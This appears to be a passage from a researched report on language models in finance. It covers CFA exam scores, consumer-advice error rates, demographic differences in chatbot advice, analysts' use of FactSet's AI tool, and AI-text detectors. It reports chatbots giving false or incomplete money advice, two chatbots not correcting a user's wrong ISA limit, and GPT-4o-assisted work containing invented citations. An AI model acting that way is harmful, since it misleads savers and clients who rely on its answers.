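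Two years later, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 questions from eight mock exams. They included the three older OpenAI models for comparison. These are the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
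| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

All the models except ChatGPT and GPT-4 passed all three levels. The highest scores on the first two levels came from prompts that asked for only the answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. The paper's abstract wrongly lists the 97.6% as a Level II score. The Level III pass mark of 63% was an estimate, but the six newest models beat it by at least ten points, so a small error in the estimate would not change the result. The developers of these models have since released stronger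 ones.

The mock exams were recent and behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have memorised them. But Patel and colleagues could not rule out that paraphrased versions were in the training data.

### Where the models still lost marks

Calculation was no longer a weakness. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 55 quantitative methods questions in Levels I and II. On Level II, the best models had their highest error rates in ethics, at 17% to 21%, or only four or five wrong answers out of 24. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 11 of the 24 wrong. Two more mistakes would have put either model below the 50% minimum for a topic, counting both exams together.

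In one of the ethics questions GPT-5 got wrong, an analyst and his supervisor develop a portfolio model for their own use. Their employer's research director reviews it and decides the firm doesn't need it. The two then sell it to a pension manager and tell their employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they had not obtained written consent before accepting the money. According to the answer key, neither had, since they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale. GPT-5 applied the relevant standards, but more strictly than the key did.

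Other errors are debatable. One Level I question is about which statement is most accurate according to Modigliani and Miller's Proposition I, a well-known theorem about company debt. The answer in the key is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. GPT-5 rejected that statement because it belongs to Proposition II, and finance textbooks usually place it there too. When a model scores 97%, a few disputed questions make up a noticeable share of its errors.

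On Level III, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did worse on performance measurement than on ethics. Of the 12 multiple-choice questions on performance measurement, GPT-5 got 9 wrong and Gemini 3.0 Pro got 8 wrong, about what random guessing would produce. GPT-4, a much weaker model, got only 4 wrong. The Level III questions came from AnalystPrep, an exam preparation company, while those for Levels I and II came from the CFA Institute. Ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain this odd result, but 12 questions are too few to tell.

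### The role prompt and the model judge

The multiple-choice prompts told each model, "You are a CFA (chartered financial analyst) taking a test". The prompts for written answers mentioned the exam but did not assign the role. Patel and colleagues did not run the multiple-choice questions without the role, so their study cannot show how the role affected scores. Zheng and colleagues found that roles rarely improve accuracy on factual questions, which suggests that the models would have passed without it.

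The scores for written answers are less certain than the others because o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, graded them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0% and Grok 4's from 71.2% to 80.2%, but hardly changed their multiple-choice scores. The reasoning was included in the answers o4-mini graded, and models used as graders often give longer answers higher scores, so some of the gain may be due to length. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that qualified CFA charterholders check the grades.

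They also conclude that reasoning models exceed the expertise required of junior and mid-level analysts, which goes further than the evidence. A CFA question supplies the relevant facts and usually three possible answers, while an analyst at work has to find the facts first.

### Finding facts in company filings

Company filings are a better test of that part of the job. In 2023, the startup Patronus AI gave models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic varying amounts of text from filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and asked them 150 questions. Fortune (2023) reported that the models often failed to answer or gave wrong figures. The models tested are all now far out of date.

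The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind when searching* describes a larger test, Financial Touchstone, with 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports from around the world. Jan Spörer, a doctoral student, chose reports that were not in the models' training data, so the models could not answer from memory. The models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it in the reports.

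This helps explain how a model can pass Level II and still be unreliable as a research assistant. An exam case is about a thousand tokens long and includes the table the model needs. An annual report can run to hundreds of pages and contain several similar figures, such as revenue for the whole group and for one division. A model that picks the wrong figure can do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

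### Saturn's test of everyday money questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about money want help with their own pension, debts or mortgage. In September 2026, the British financial technology company Saturn published *Artificial Authority*, which covers 121 such questions. Saturn put each question to 18 models five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. After excluding one retired model, Saturn found that 57% of the remaining answers were wrong or incomplete.

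Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The hard questions combined several tax rules and called for precise figures.

| Models | Wrong or incomplete, all questions | Wrong or incomplete, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
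| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Best: Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 39% | 67% |
| Worst: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 99% |

Even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, 46% of answers failed. Paid models failed 49% of the time overall, 14 percentage points less often than free ones. The best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna on its "max" setting, failed 56% of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the test.

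Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with general chatbots for people who need help with money. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that the company planned to launch a product meant to make regulated advice cheap enough for smaller clients. The launch was planned for September, the month the test came out. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, has also called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, to regulate AI advice.

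Saturn's own team ran the test, and its choice of questions and scoring rule strongly affected the headline figures, though this does not make them wrong. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, describes more than a dozen other news outlets as independent corroboration, but an outlet that reports Saturn's figures has not repeated the test. The figures also cover only chatbots, so they do not show how a human adviser would have scored under the same rule.

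### How much of the 57% was false

Most failed answers left something out. According to Randall, 18.4% of them lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. If each failed answer belongs to only one category, about 3 or 4 in every 100 answers contained an invented rule, and about 32 in 100 failed because they were incomplete. If those incomplete answers had passed, the overall pass rate would have been about three-quarters.

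Like a medical plan with many parts, a long answer is more likely to fail an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of including each required point, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer passes is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.9^n$$

where n is the number of required points. It is 53% for six points, 43% for eight and 12% for twenty. These numbers of points are invented, but the results come close to Saturn's pass rates of 54% on easy questions, 43% overall and 12% on hard ones. The models may therefore have been about equally reliable on each point in easy and hard questions.

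Omissions can still be expensive, because someone who gets an otherwise perfect explanation of a tax relief without the deadline for claiming it may lose the money. In the medical test by Wu and colleagues, omissions accounted for most of the severe errors. Unlike the medical test's score, Saturn's pass rate gives a missing detail and a dangerous mistake the same weight.

Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* lists some of the more serious errors. Claude told a graduate that moving abroad would allow them to stop repaying a student loan, which is false and could lead to higher repayments. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment break would not affect their credit score, although it can. Some models advised people in debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. This is standard advice for minimising interest, but someone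 behind on rent or council tax who follows it could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

### How a pension error could cost £17,500

The most expensive error that Saturn publicised was made by Claude Haiku 4.5 and concerned pension tax. It could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the British tax authority. The published account does not name the rule or show the calculation, but exceeding the limit on pension contributions is one way to incur a charge of that size.

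*Are you paying too much into your pension?*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, explains the annual limit on pension contributions that receive tax relief. Most people can pay in up to £60,000. For high earners, the limit gradually falls as income rises, to as little as £10,000. More than 30,400 people exceeded their limit in the 2024–25 tax year.

Suppose a saver's limit is £10,000, but a chatbot gives the usual figure of £60,000. The saver pays in £48,900 and has no unused allowance from earlier years. The calculation has two steps:

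1. The excess is £48,900 − £10,000 = £38,900.
2. At an income tax rate of 45%, the charge is £38,900 × 0.45 = £17,505.

Part of this charge would only recover tax relief on the excess, so the saver's net loss would be less than £17,500. But they would pay tax on the same money again when they withdrew it.

The chatbot's answer would be right for most people. To get it right for this saver, the chatbot would have to ask about their income or explain that the limit is lower for high earners. Saturn's scoring rule would probably count the missing warning as an omission, although it would cost this saver as much as a false statement.

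### Whether different chatbots give the same advice

A person could try to catch such errors by asking several chatbots. In a study published in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude at the University of Georgia compared advice from seven: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Peat (2026) describes the study in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*

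The researchers wrote three fictional cases. A 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000 asks how much to keep for emergencies. A similar person who dislikes risk asks how to invest $300,000. A married 67-year-old retiree asks how much to withdraw from savings each year. The wording was the same for every chatbot, and only the person's race and gender changed.

Whatever the retiree's race or gender, all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year, a familiar rule of thumb in financial planning. Their agreement is weak evidence that 4% was right for this couple, because the rule probably appears many times in the training data of all seven models.

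The advice on emergency savings varied more. Claude recommended $37,500 each time, about $10,000 more than the average of the other chatbots. On an income of $100,000, Claude's figure is four and a half months' pay, and the others' average is a little over three. Planners commonly suggest three to six months of living costs, so both amounts are reasonable. Chatterjee and Cude considered the chatbots' advice sound overall.

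The differences by race and gender are harder to justify. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people in the same position. Meta AI suggested safer portfolios with fewer stocks for women, and DeepSeek advised African American investors to hold no cash. Chatterjee suggests a model may assume a man from a minority would need longer to find a new job. That might be true on average, but the person in the case had not asked for advice based on racial averages.

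The study by Choukhmane and colleagues is stronger evidence of a gender gap in stock advice because it is much larger. The Georgia study covers more chatbots but only three cases, so some of the differences could come from ordinary variation between one answer and the next.

### Why exam scores and consumer results differ

Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro came first overall in the CFA study, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 73% of Saturn's tests, the second-worst result. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have much less financial knowledge than 3.0 Pro, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests.

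Scoring seems to be the largest factor. Each CFA multiple-choice question has three options, so a model can get about a third right by guessing, and it loses no marks for omitting a warning. Saturn's rule gives no credit to an answer that includes only nine of ten required points. The CFA's written questions allow partial credit.

The choice of models explains less of the difference in results. Patel and colleagues tested leading models, while Saturn included weaker free ones, but even the best of the paid models in Saturn's test failed 39% of the time. The results for free models matter to people who can't afford an adviser and use a free chatbot instead.

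Exam questions are also complete and accurate, while people leave out facts or get them wrong. Which? asked chatbots how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the error and gave advice that could have led the user to exceed the limit. A CFA exam doesn't test whether a model will correct a user's mistake. Missing facts probably explain less of Saturn's result on hard questions, because those questions were detailed scenarios.

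Consumer questions depend more on rules and prices that change. The standard pension limit rose from £40,000 to £60,000 in April 2023, so a model that relies on older text could give the old figure. Savings rates can change from week to week. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Which?, 2026) compared ChatGPT's figures for British savings accounts with market data from 10 March. Only the rates for regular savings accounts were right.

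Out-of-date rules caused only 2.3% of the failures in Saturn's test, so they explain little of the 57%. Outdated information may matter more for questions about current prices.

A chatbot that searches the web can give current figures, but only if it finds a good source. When Which? asked about a reduction in council tax, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked to an Instagram video for a question about ISAs. Google objected that the research seemed to rest on just 15 queries. That is enough to show that chatbots sometimes use poor sources, but too few to estimate how often.

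A fairer comparison would test the same models on both kinds of question and score each answer separately for false statements and for omissions. Users have no such scores, and Randall reports that wrong answers in Saturn's test sounded as authoritative as right ones.

### What regulators have said

The FCA's Mills Review, a July 2026 report on AI in consumer finance, found that 26% of consumers trust general AI tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. It warned that people who follow such advice may have no protection if it is wrong, according to Actuarial Post.

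On 19 October 2026, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called on AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial guidance. Chen reports that the regulator decided to make the limits of its protection clearer to consumers rather than extend its powers to general chatbots.

People can learn from a disclaimer that they are not getting regulated advice, but if the same disclaimer appears under every answer, it does not help them decide which answers to doubt. In the pension example, a note that the limit depends on income would be far more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

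American regulators have concentrated on financial firms. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, told firms to approve each use of generative AI in advance and have a person review anything customers see. In 2026, the SEC's inspectors are checking whether firms' claims about their AI are accurate. Chen considers these requirements a minimum for any firm that uses AI with customers. These requirements would cover a broker's own chatbot, but not a saver who asks ChatGPT how much to pay into a pension.

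## Financial analysts who write reports with AI

Analysts at banks and brokerages write reports on listed companies for investors, usually with a forecast of earnings per share. They have the training to check an AI tool's output, and their forecasts can later be compared with the company's actual results. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studies what happened to these reports after FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added AI to its platform.

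FactSet announced the AI tool, Mercury, on 14 December 2023. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, such as which companies have rising debt, and get charts and explanations based on FactSet's databases. The study's data end in October 2024, so the language models behind Mercury were much weaker than current ones.

### Reports with and without FactSet

Xue and colleagues compared reports that cite FactSet as a source with reports that do not, before and after the launch. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 46,853 pairs of a report and a company, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo account for about 60% of the reports. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the FactSet group:

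$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

where F is the average for FactSet reports and O is the average for other reports. FactSet reports went from about 19 sources to 24, while other reports stayed roughly level, so the effect is about five sources. The full estimate, which also adjusts for the date, the analyst, the company and the brokerage, is almost the same.

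This comparison shows the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Mercury. They mostly moved together before the launch, which supports that assumption. The researchers could not see who used Mercury, so the comparison also relies on a FactSet citation after the launch being a fair sign of AI use. An analyst may have cited FactSet for a share price without ever opening the AI tool.

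The study's biggest weakness is that analysts chose when to use FactSet. The share of reports citing it rose from about 25% in late 2023 to about 50% a year later, so the FactSet group was not the same before and after. A report that cites many sources is also more likely to cite FactSet. To reduce this problem, Xue and colleagues classified each analyst, rather than each report, as a user or non-user and dropped analysts who switched. The estimated increase in sources cited in the text fell from 2.3 to 1.4 per report but remained statistically significant. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every effect of analysts' choices.

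Reports became richer in the first quarter of 2024, by nearly as much as in later quarters. Yet by the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its preview programme for AI products had only a little over 50 clients. Unless the brokerages in the study were among the earliest users, something other than Mercury may have contributed to the early increase.

### Richer reports

The researchers had GPT-4o mini read each report in short segments and list its sources, topics and methods. Two students checked 198 segments, and the combined rate of wrong and missing items was 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods. The estimated changes were:

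| Content of a report | Average before launch | Change linked to FactSet after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in the text | 8.4 | +2.3 (27%) |
| Sources in figures | 3.4 | +1.0 (29%) |
| Sources in tables | 7.4 | +1.7 (23%) |
| Topics about the company | 12.0 | +2.9 (24%) |
| Topics about the industry | 5.4 | +1.4 (26%) |
| Topics about the wider economy | 6.3 | +1.5 (24%) |
| Methods for analysing past results | 1.6 | +0.2 (11%) |
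| Valuation methods | 2.8 | +0.5 (19%) |
| Forecasting methods | 3.7 | +1.0 (27%) |

All nine increases are statistically significant, but longer reports account for much of them. Among reports of similar length, the increase in text sources was only 0.9. Xue and colleagues argue that length is part of AI's effect, since analysts with more material write more. The 0.9 figure is the better measure of whether each page contains more information.

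Reports also seemed to come out faster, but the gain is uncertain. On average, 29% appeared within three days of a company's earnings announcement, and the share rose by 3.3 percentage points for FactSet reports after the launch. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 6.5 points, and the effect disappears in some of the paper's other tests.

### Less accurate forecasts

To measure accuracy, Xue and colleagues compared each forecast with those of other analysts who covered the same company in the previous 90 days:

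$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{median error of all analysts} - \text{analyst's own error}}{\text{standard deviation of all errors}}$$

After the launch, accuracy fell by 0.157 for FactSet reports relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.26. Suppose the median error is 10 cents per share and the standard deviation is 8 cents. A forecast that misses by 6 cents would then score 0.5, and a drop of 0.157 would mean missing by about 1.3 cents more.

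The 2025 version of the paper put the increase in forecast errors much higher, at 59%, or 44 cents per share. That version measured errors in dollars, so a few very bad forecasts could strongly affect the result. The median error was 26 cents, but the largest was $12.66. One of the alternative measures in the revised version puts the increase at about 6% of the average error of analysts covering the same company. The decline in accuracy is therefore probably real but much smaller than 59% suggests.

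Accuracy fell in all the main robustness tests, although in two of them the decline was significant only at the 10% level. It fell by 0.10 when the researchers classified each analyst as an AI user or non-user, and by 0.07 when they classified each brokerage as a whole.

### Why more information could make a forecast worse

Xue and colleagues think that Mercury gave analysts more information than they had time to check and combine. The decision is easy when an analyst finds six reasons to expect higher earnings and one to expect lower earnings, but with eight reasons against seven, the analyst has to weigh them all to arrive at a single number.

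In support of this explanation, accuracy fell most among analysts who were likely to be short of time.

| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies covered | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of team (small or large) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Companies with revised forecasts that day (several or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

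The pattern is consistent, but only the difference for the number of companies covered is significant at the 5% level, and that is with a one-sided test. The other two are significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence that conflicting information explains the fall in accuracy is weaker. GPT-4o mini labelled each item in a report as pointing to higher earnings, lower earnings or neither. The items in FactSet reports conflicted slightly more after the launch, and forecasts were less accurate in reports with more conflict. However, conflict rose by only 0.016 on the paper's scale, and each full point on that scale went with a fall in accuracy of 0.256. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.004, so conflict as measured explains less than 3% of the total fall of 0.157, though conflict may be hard to measure.

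The researchers also trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the information in each report. After the launch, the analysts' forecasts became less accurate, but the program's did not. The researchers conclude that the information was still good and that people had trouble using it. That is plausible, but the program also received the company's accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts, which could have kept it accurate even if the reports had become less informative.

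### Explanations the researchers tested

As a placebo test, Xue and colleagues repeated the analysis with reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ instead of FactSet. None of the nine content measures rose significantly, and neither speed nor accuracy changed. This makes an industry-wide trend unlikely, because if all data platforms had improved at about the same time, these reports should have changed too. However, Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls in January 2024, so the test does not compare FactSet with platforms that had no AI. Analysts in either group could also have used ChatGPT or their bank's own AI tools.

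Invented or irrelevant information could also have made forecasts worse. The researchers found that the positive and negative items in FactSet reports predicted earnings as well as those in other reports, which is evidence against a general decline in quality. But this test could miss an occasional false figure, and nobody checked the reports fact by fact. Repetitive or unreadable text is a less likely cause, since neither repetition nor readability changed significantly. Hasty work doesn't seem to be the cause either, because accuracy did not fall more in reports published soon after an earnings announcement.

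Other studies link AI to better forecasts. Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, found that analysts at banks with larger AI investments made timelier and higher-quality forecasts, possibly because they had more time to gather private information. They found a similar pattern after Morgan Stanley introduced AskResearchGPT, its AI research assistant. *AI-powered Analysts* also reports more accurate forecasts at brokerages that had invested more in AI, partly because AI reduced the effects of decision fatigue. This fatigue finding is nearly the opposite of the FactSet result, in which busy analysts lost the most accuracy.

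These results may be compatible because the studies cover different ways of introducing AI. A bank that builds its own tools may also train its analysts and change how they work, whereas FactSet added Mercury to a platform that analysts already used. Banks that invest heavily in AI may also have better analysts to begin with. None of these studies assigned AI tools at random, so the effect of AI on forecast accuracy is still unsettled.

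### Checking whether AI shaped the text

Because a FactSet citation doesn't prove that the analyst used AI, Xue and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the writing. They used three measures:

- **Perplexity** is how hard a text's wording is for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have lower perplexity.
- **Burstiness** is how much perplexity varies between sentences. AI-written text tends to be more even.
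- **GPTZero** is a commercial detector, which they ran on a random sample of about 2,000 reports.

Perplexity in FactSet reports rose slightly after the launch, but the change was not significant. Burstiness fell, and the share of reports that GPTZero flagged rose by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 43), but both results were significant only at the 10% level. The paper's main text cites the burstiness and GPTZero results as support and leaves the perplexity result to the appendix.

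These results are weak evidence that AI helped write some of the reports. They do not show that the AI was Mercury, because text from ChatGPT could have the same style. FactSet reports also had lower perplexity before Mercury existed, so predictable wording alone does not prove AI use. A lack of AI style would not rule out AI use, because analysts could use Mercury to find figures and draw charts, then write every sentence themselves. The researchers accept these limits and describe the check as supporting evidence. Even perfect detection of AI text would not show whether the AI had made the forecast worse.

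### How investors respond

In the FactSet study, trading around the publication of a report rose less when the report cited FactSet after the launch. The difference was 21% of the average increase in trading. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for month-to-month changes, so it is less dependable than the fall in accuracy.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes stronger evidence from Bradshaw, Ma and colleagues, who studied about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, where investors publish their own analysis. Detectors identified up to 13.5% of articles as AI-assisted before the site began enforcing a ban in 2023. Trading volume rose by 15.6% in the ten minutes after a human-written article appeared, but by 8.0% after an AI-assisted one. AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site had a larger effect than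 those by newcomers, so part of the difference may come from which contributors used AI.

AI also let people write about companies that analysts had neglected. The proportion of companies the site covered rose from about 40% to 47% at the peak of AI use, and stocks became easier to trade. A mediocre article about a small company may be more useful to investors than no article.

How strongly investors respond to an article is a poor measure of its quality. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that the sentiment of AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha predicted future returns. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for speculative trading, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and were followed by higher trading volume and volatility.

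Investors may also discount advice because they know it comes from AI. In experiments described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), investors distrusted AI forecasts, and naming ChatGPT as the source did not reduce their distrust. This distrust is unlikely to explain the FactSet result, because investors cannot tell from a FactSet citation whether the analyst used AI.

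Clients nevertheless expect more AI-written research. IPE, a trade publication for institutional investors, reports that 70% of large asset managers expect AI to produce routine company coverage over time. Substantive Research, the data company that produced the figure, also counted 736 mid-level analysts leaving the market between 2023 and 2026. If the remaining analysts each have to cover more companies, they will face the conditions under which accuracy fell most in the FactSet study.

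### Errors in a paid report, and who answers for them

The best-documented case of AI errors in paid professional work is a consulting report by Deloitte's Australian firm, which charged the government 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) to review its system for enforcing welfare rules. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors after a government department put the report on its website.

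Deloitte replaced the report, dated 4 July 2025, with a corrected version dated 26 September. According to Business Now, Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. If that is right, the invented references had not supported the findings.

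Citations to nonexistent papers are easier to catch than a poor forecast because anyone can search for the paper, as Deloitte's reviewers could have done before publication. If an analyst gives too much weight to one of fifteen accurate facts, checking the facts won't reveal the mistake, which becomes visible only when the company announces its earnings.

The analyst who signs a report and the firm that publishes it remain responsible for it, whatever software they used. In the United States, an SEC rule called Regulation Analyst Certification requires analysts to certify that the views in a research report accurately reflect their own. The brokerage must also supervise its research. In the Australian case, Deloitte settled a dispute with its client by paying the refund, but the case did not establish who would be liable if an investor lost money because of an AI error in an analyst's report.

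## Detecting AI-written answers in medicine and finance

A reader who knows that a language model wrote an answer can decide how carefully to check it, but most answers aren't labeled. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out whether people or software can tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, they published HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The English part has 24,322 questions, including 1,248 about medicine and 3,933 about finance.

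Only some of the human "experts" were professionals. The medical answers come from MedDialog, a collection of online conversations between patients and doctors. The financial answers come from investment posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where anyone can reply, so the writers could have been advisers or hobbyists.

### Who recognised ChatGPT's answers

Guo and colleagues tested 17 volunteers, eight who used ChatGPT often and nine who had never heard of it. Each volunteer read a question with a single answer and judged whether ChatGPT had written the answer. In a separate test, the frequent users saw both the human and the ChatGPT answer and chose the one they would find more helpful if they had asked the question.

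| | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers that frequent users recognised | 97% | 73% |
| ChatGPT answers that newcomers recognised | 50% | 58% |
| Average length, human answers | 93 words | 202 words |
| Average length, ChatGPT answers | 210 words | 226 words |
| Cases where readers preferred ChatGPT's answer | 23% | 60% |

Length probably explains much of the difference in detection between the two fields. ChatGPT's medical answers were more than twice as long as the doctors', while its financial answers were only 12% longer than the human ones. Newcomers saw the same medical answers but did no better than chance, so length was a useful clue only to people familiar with ChatGPT. Vocabulary was another possible clue. The doctors used 11,847 different words in their answers, while ChatGPT used only 7,694 despite writing far more text.

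The recognition rates cover only ChatGPT's answers, so they do not show how often volunteers mistook a human answer for ChatGPT's. Someone who said "ChatGPT" every time would have scored 100%. The samples were also small, with about 30 questions per field and two to five volunteers for each.

Guo and colleagues suggest that readers preferred the doctors' answers because they were short and direct, while ChatGPT's financial answers contained more specific suggestions. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople preferred AI medical answers to doctors' answers, but all the answers were about the same length. The judges in HC3 could also recognise almost all of ChatGPT's medical answers, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their choice.

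### How the detectors worked

The simplest of the HC3 detectors uses a method called GLTR, which measures how predictable a text is. It has three steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the text from the beginning and ranks every possible next token by probability.
2. The program records the rank of the token that actually comes next. After "Take the tablets with", the word "food" might rank first and "marmalade" several thousandth.
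3. It counts how many tokens fall in the top 10, the top 100, the top 1,000 and below that, and a simple statistical model converts the four counts into a probability that ChatGPT wrote the text.

This works because language models mostly choose likely tokens, while people more often choose unlikely ones. Many detectors summarise the same information as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

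where N is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the language model gave to token t. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. ChatGPT's answers in HC3 generally had lower perplexity than the human ones.

The second type of detector starts with RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text rather than writing it. Guo and colleagues trained it on labelled human and ChatGPT answers, from which it learned the features that distinguish the two. One version received the question along with the answer.

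On complete answers, RoBERTa's F1 score was above 0.99 in both medicine and finance, and GLTR's was 0.97 to 0.98. When RoBERTa was trained on complete answers but tested on single sentences, its F1 fell to between 0.79 and 0.86 in these fields. Training it on sentences largely solved this problem. However, the test answers came from the same websites and the same version of ChatGPT as the training answers.

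### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar subjects

A detector trained on HC3 may learn features specific to that collection instead of general differences between how people and language models write. In HC3, phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" were typical of ChatGPT, while "Hmm" and "Nope" were typical of people. A hospital letter or a company report contains neither kind of phrase. This difference between a detector's training texts and the texts it must judge is called domain shift.

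Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained RoBERTa on an expanded version of HC3 and tested it on news articles. The model caught nearly all the AI-written articles but labelled 43% of the 1,199 human-written ones as AI. After training on a more varied collection, it wrongly flagged only one human article but missed 52% of the AI-written ones. They also found that detectors often mistake formal, factual human writing for AI text because its sentences are even in style. Medical and financial writing is often formal and factual too.

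A detector can have a high AUROC and still give many human texts a high probability of being AI-written. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) trained RoBERTa on nine kinds of text, such as reviews, stories and scientific writing, and tested it on a tenth. It repeated this until each kind had been left out once. The average AUROC was 0.934, but the detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 95%.

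Both figures can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every AI text a score of 99.9% and every human text a score of 97%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who treats scores above 95% as proof of AI use would accuse every human author. Almost all the confident mistakes in the study were of this kind.

A higher threshold would fix the hypothetical detector, but choosing one requires texts from the new subject that are known to be written by humans. A default threshold can flag far too many human texts as AI-written. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR's false positive rate on a broad set of human texts was 99.3% at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

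Shen and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adapting a second detector with ten human and ten AI texts from each new subject, then combining its scores with the original detector's. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, this raised the share of AI texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%. The method takes little effort, but it still missed nearly a third of the AI texts.

### Newer results on medical and financial text

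Results on medical text vary widely between detectors. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on hospital records from the MIMIC database and research text from PubMed, an index of medical papers. Their own detector, WaveDetect, uses rhythms in how predictable each token is, and was not trained on any of the medical text.

| Detector | AUROC, hospital records | AUROC, PubMed text |
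|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| RoBERTa (older OpenAI version) | 0.608 | 0.394 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.699 | 0.879 |
| FourierGPT | 0.938 | 0.996 |
| RepreGuard | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| Binoculars | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| WaveDetect, basic training data | 0.925 | 0.692 |
| WaveDetect, full training data | 0.955 | 0.962 |

RADAR's scores are far below 0.5, so it usually rated human medical text as more likely to be AI-written than AI text. Binoculars did much better. It compares how predictable a text is to two language models, which partly corrects for subjects where both human and AI text is hard to predict. The two versions of WaveDetect have the same design, but training on more varied data raised the AUROC on PubMed text from 0.692 to 0.962.

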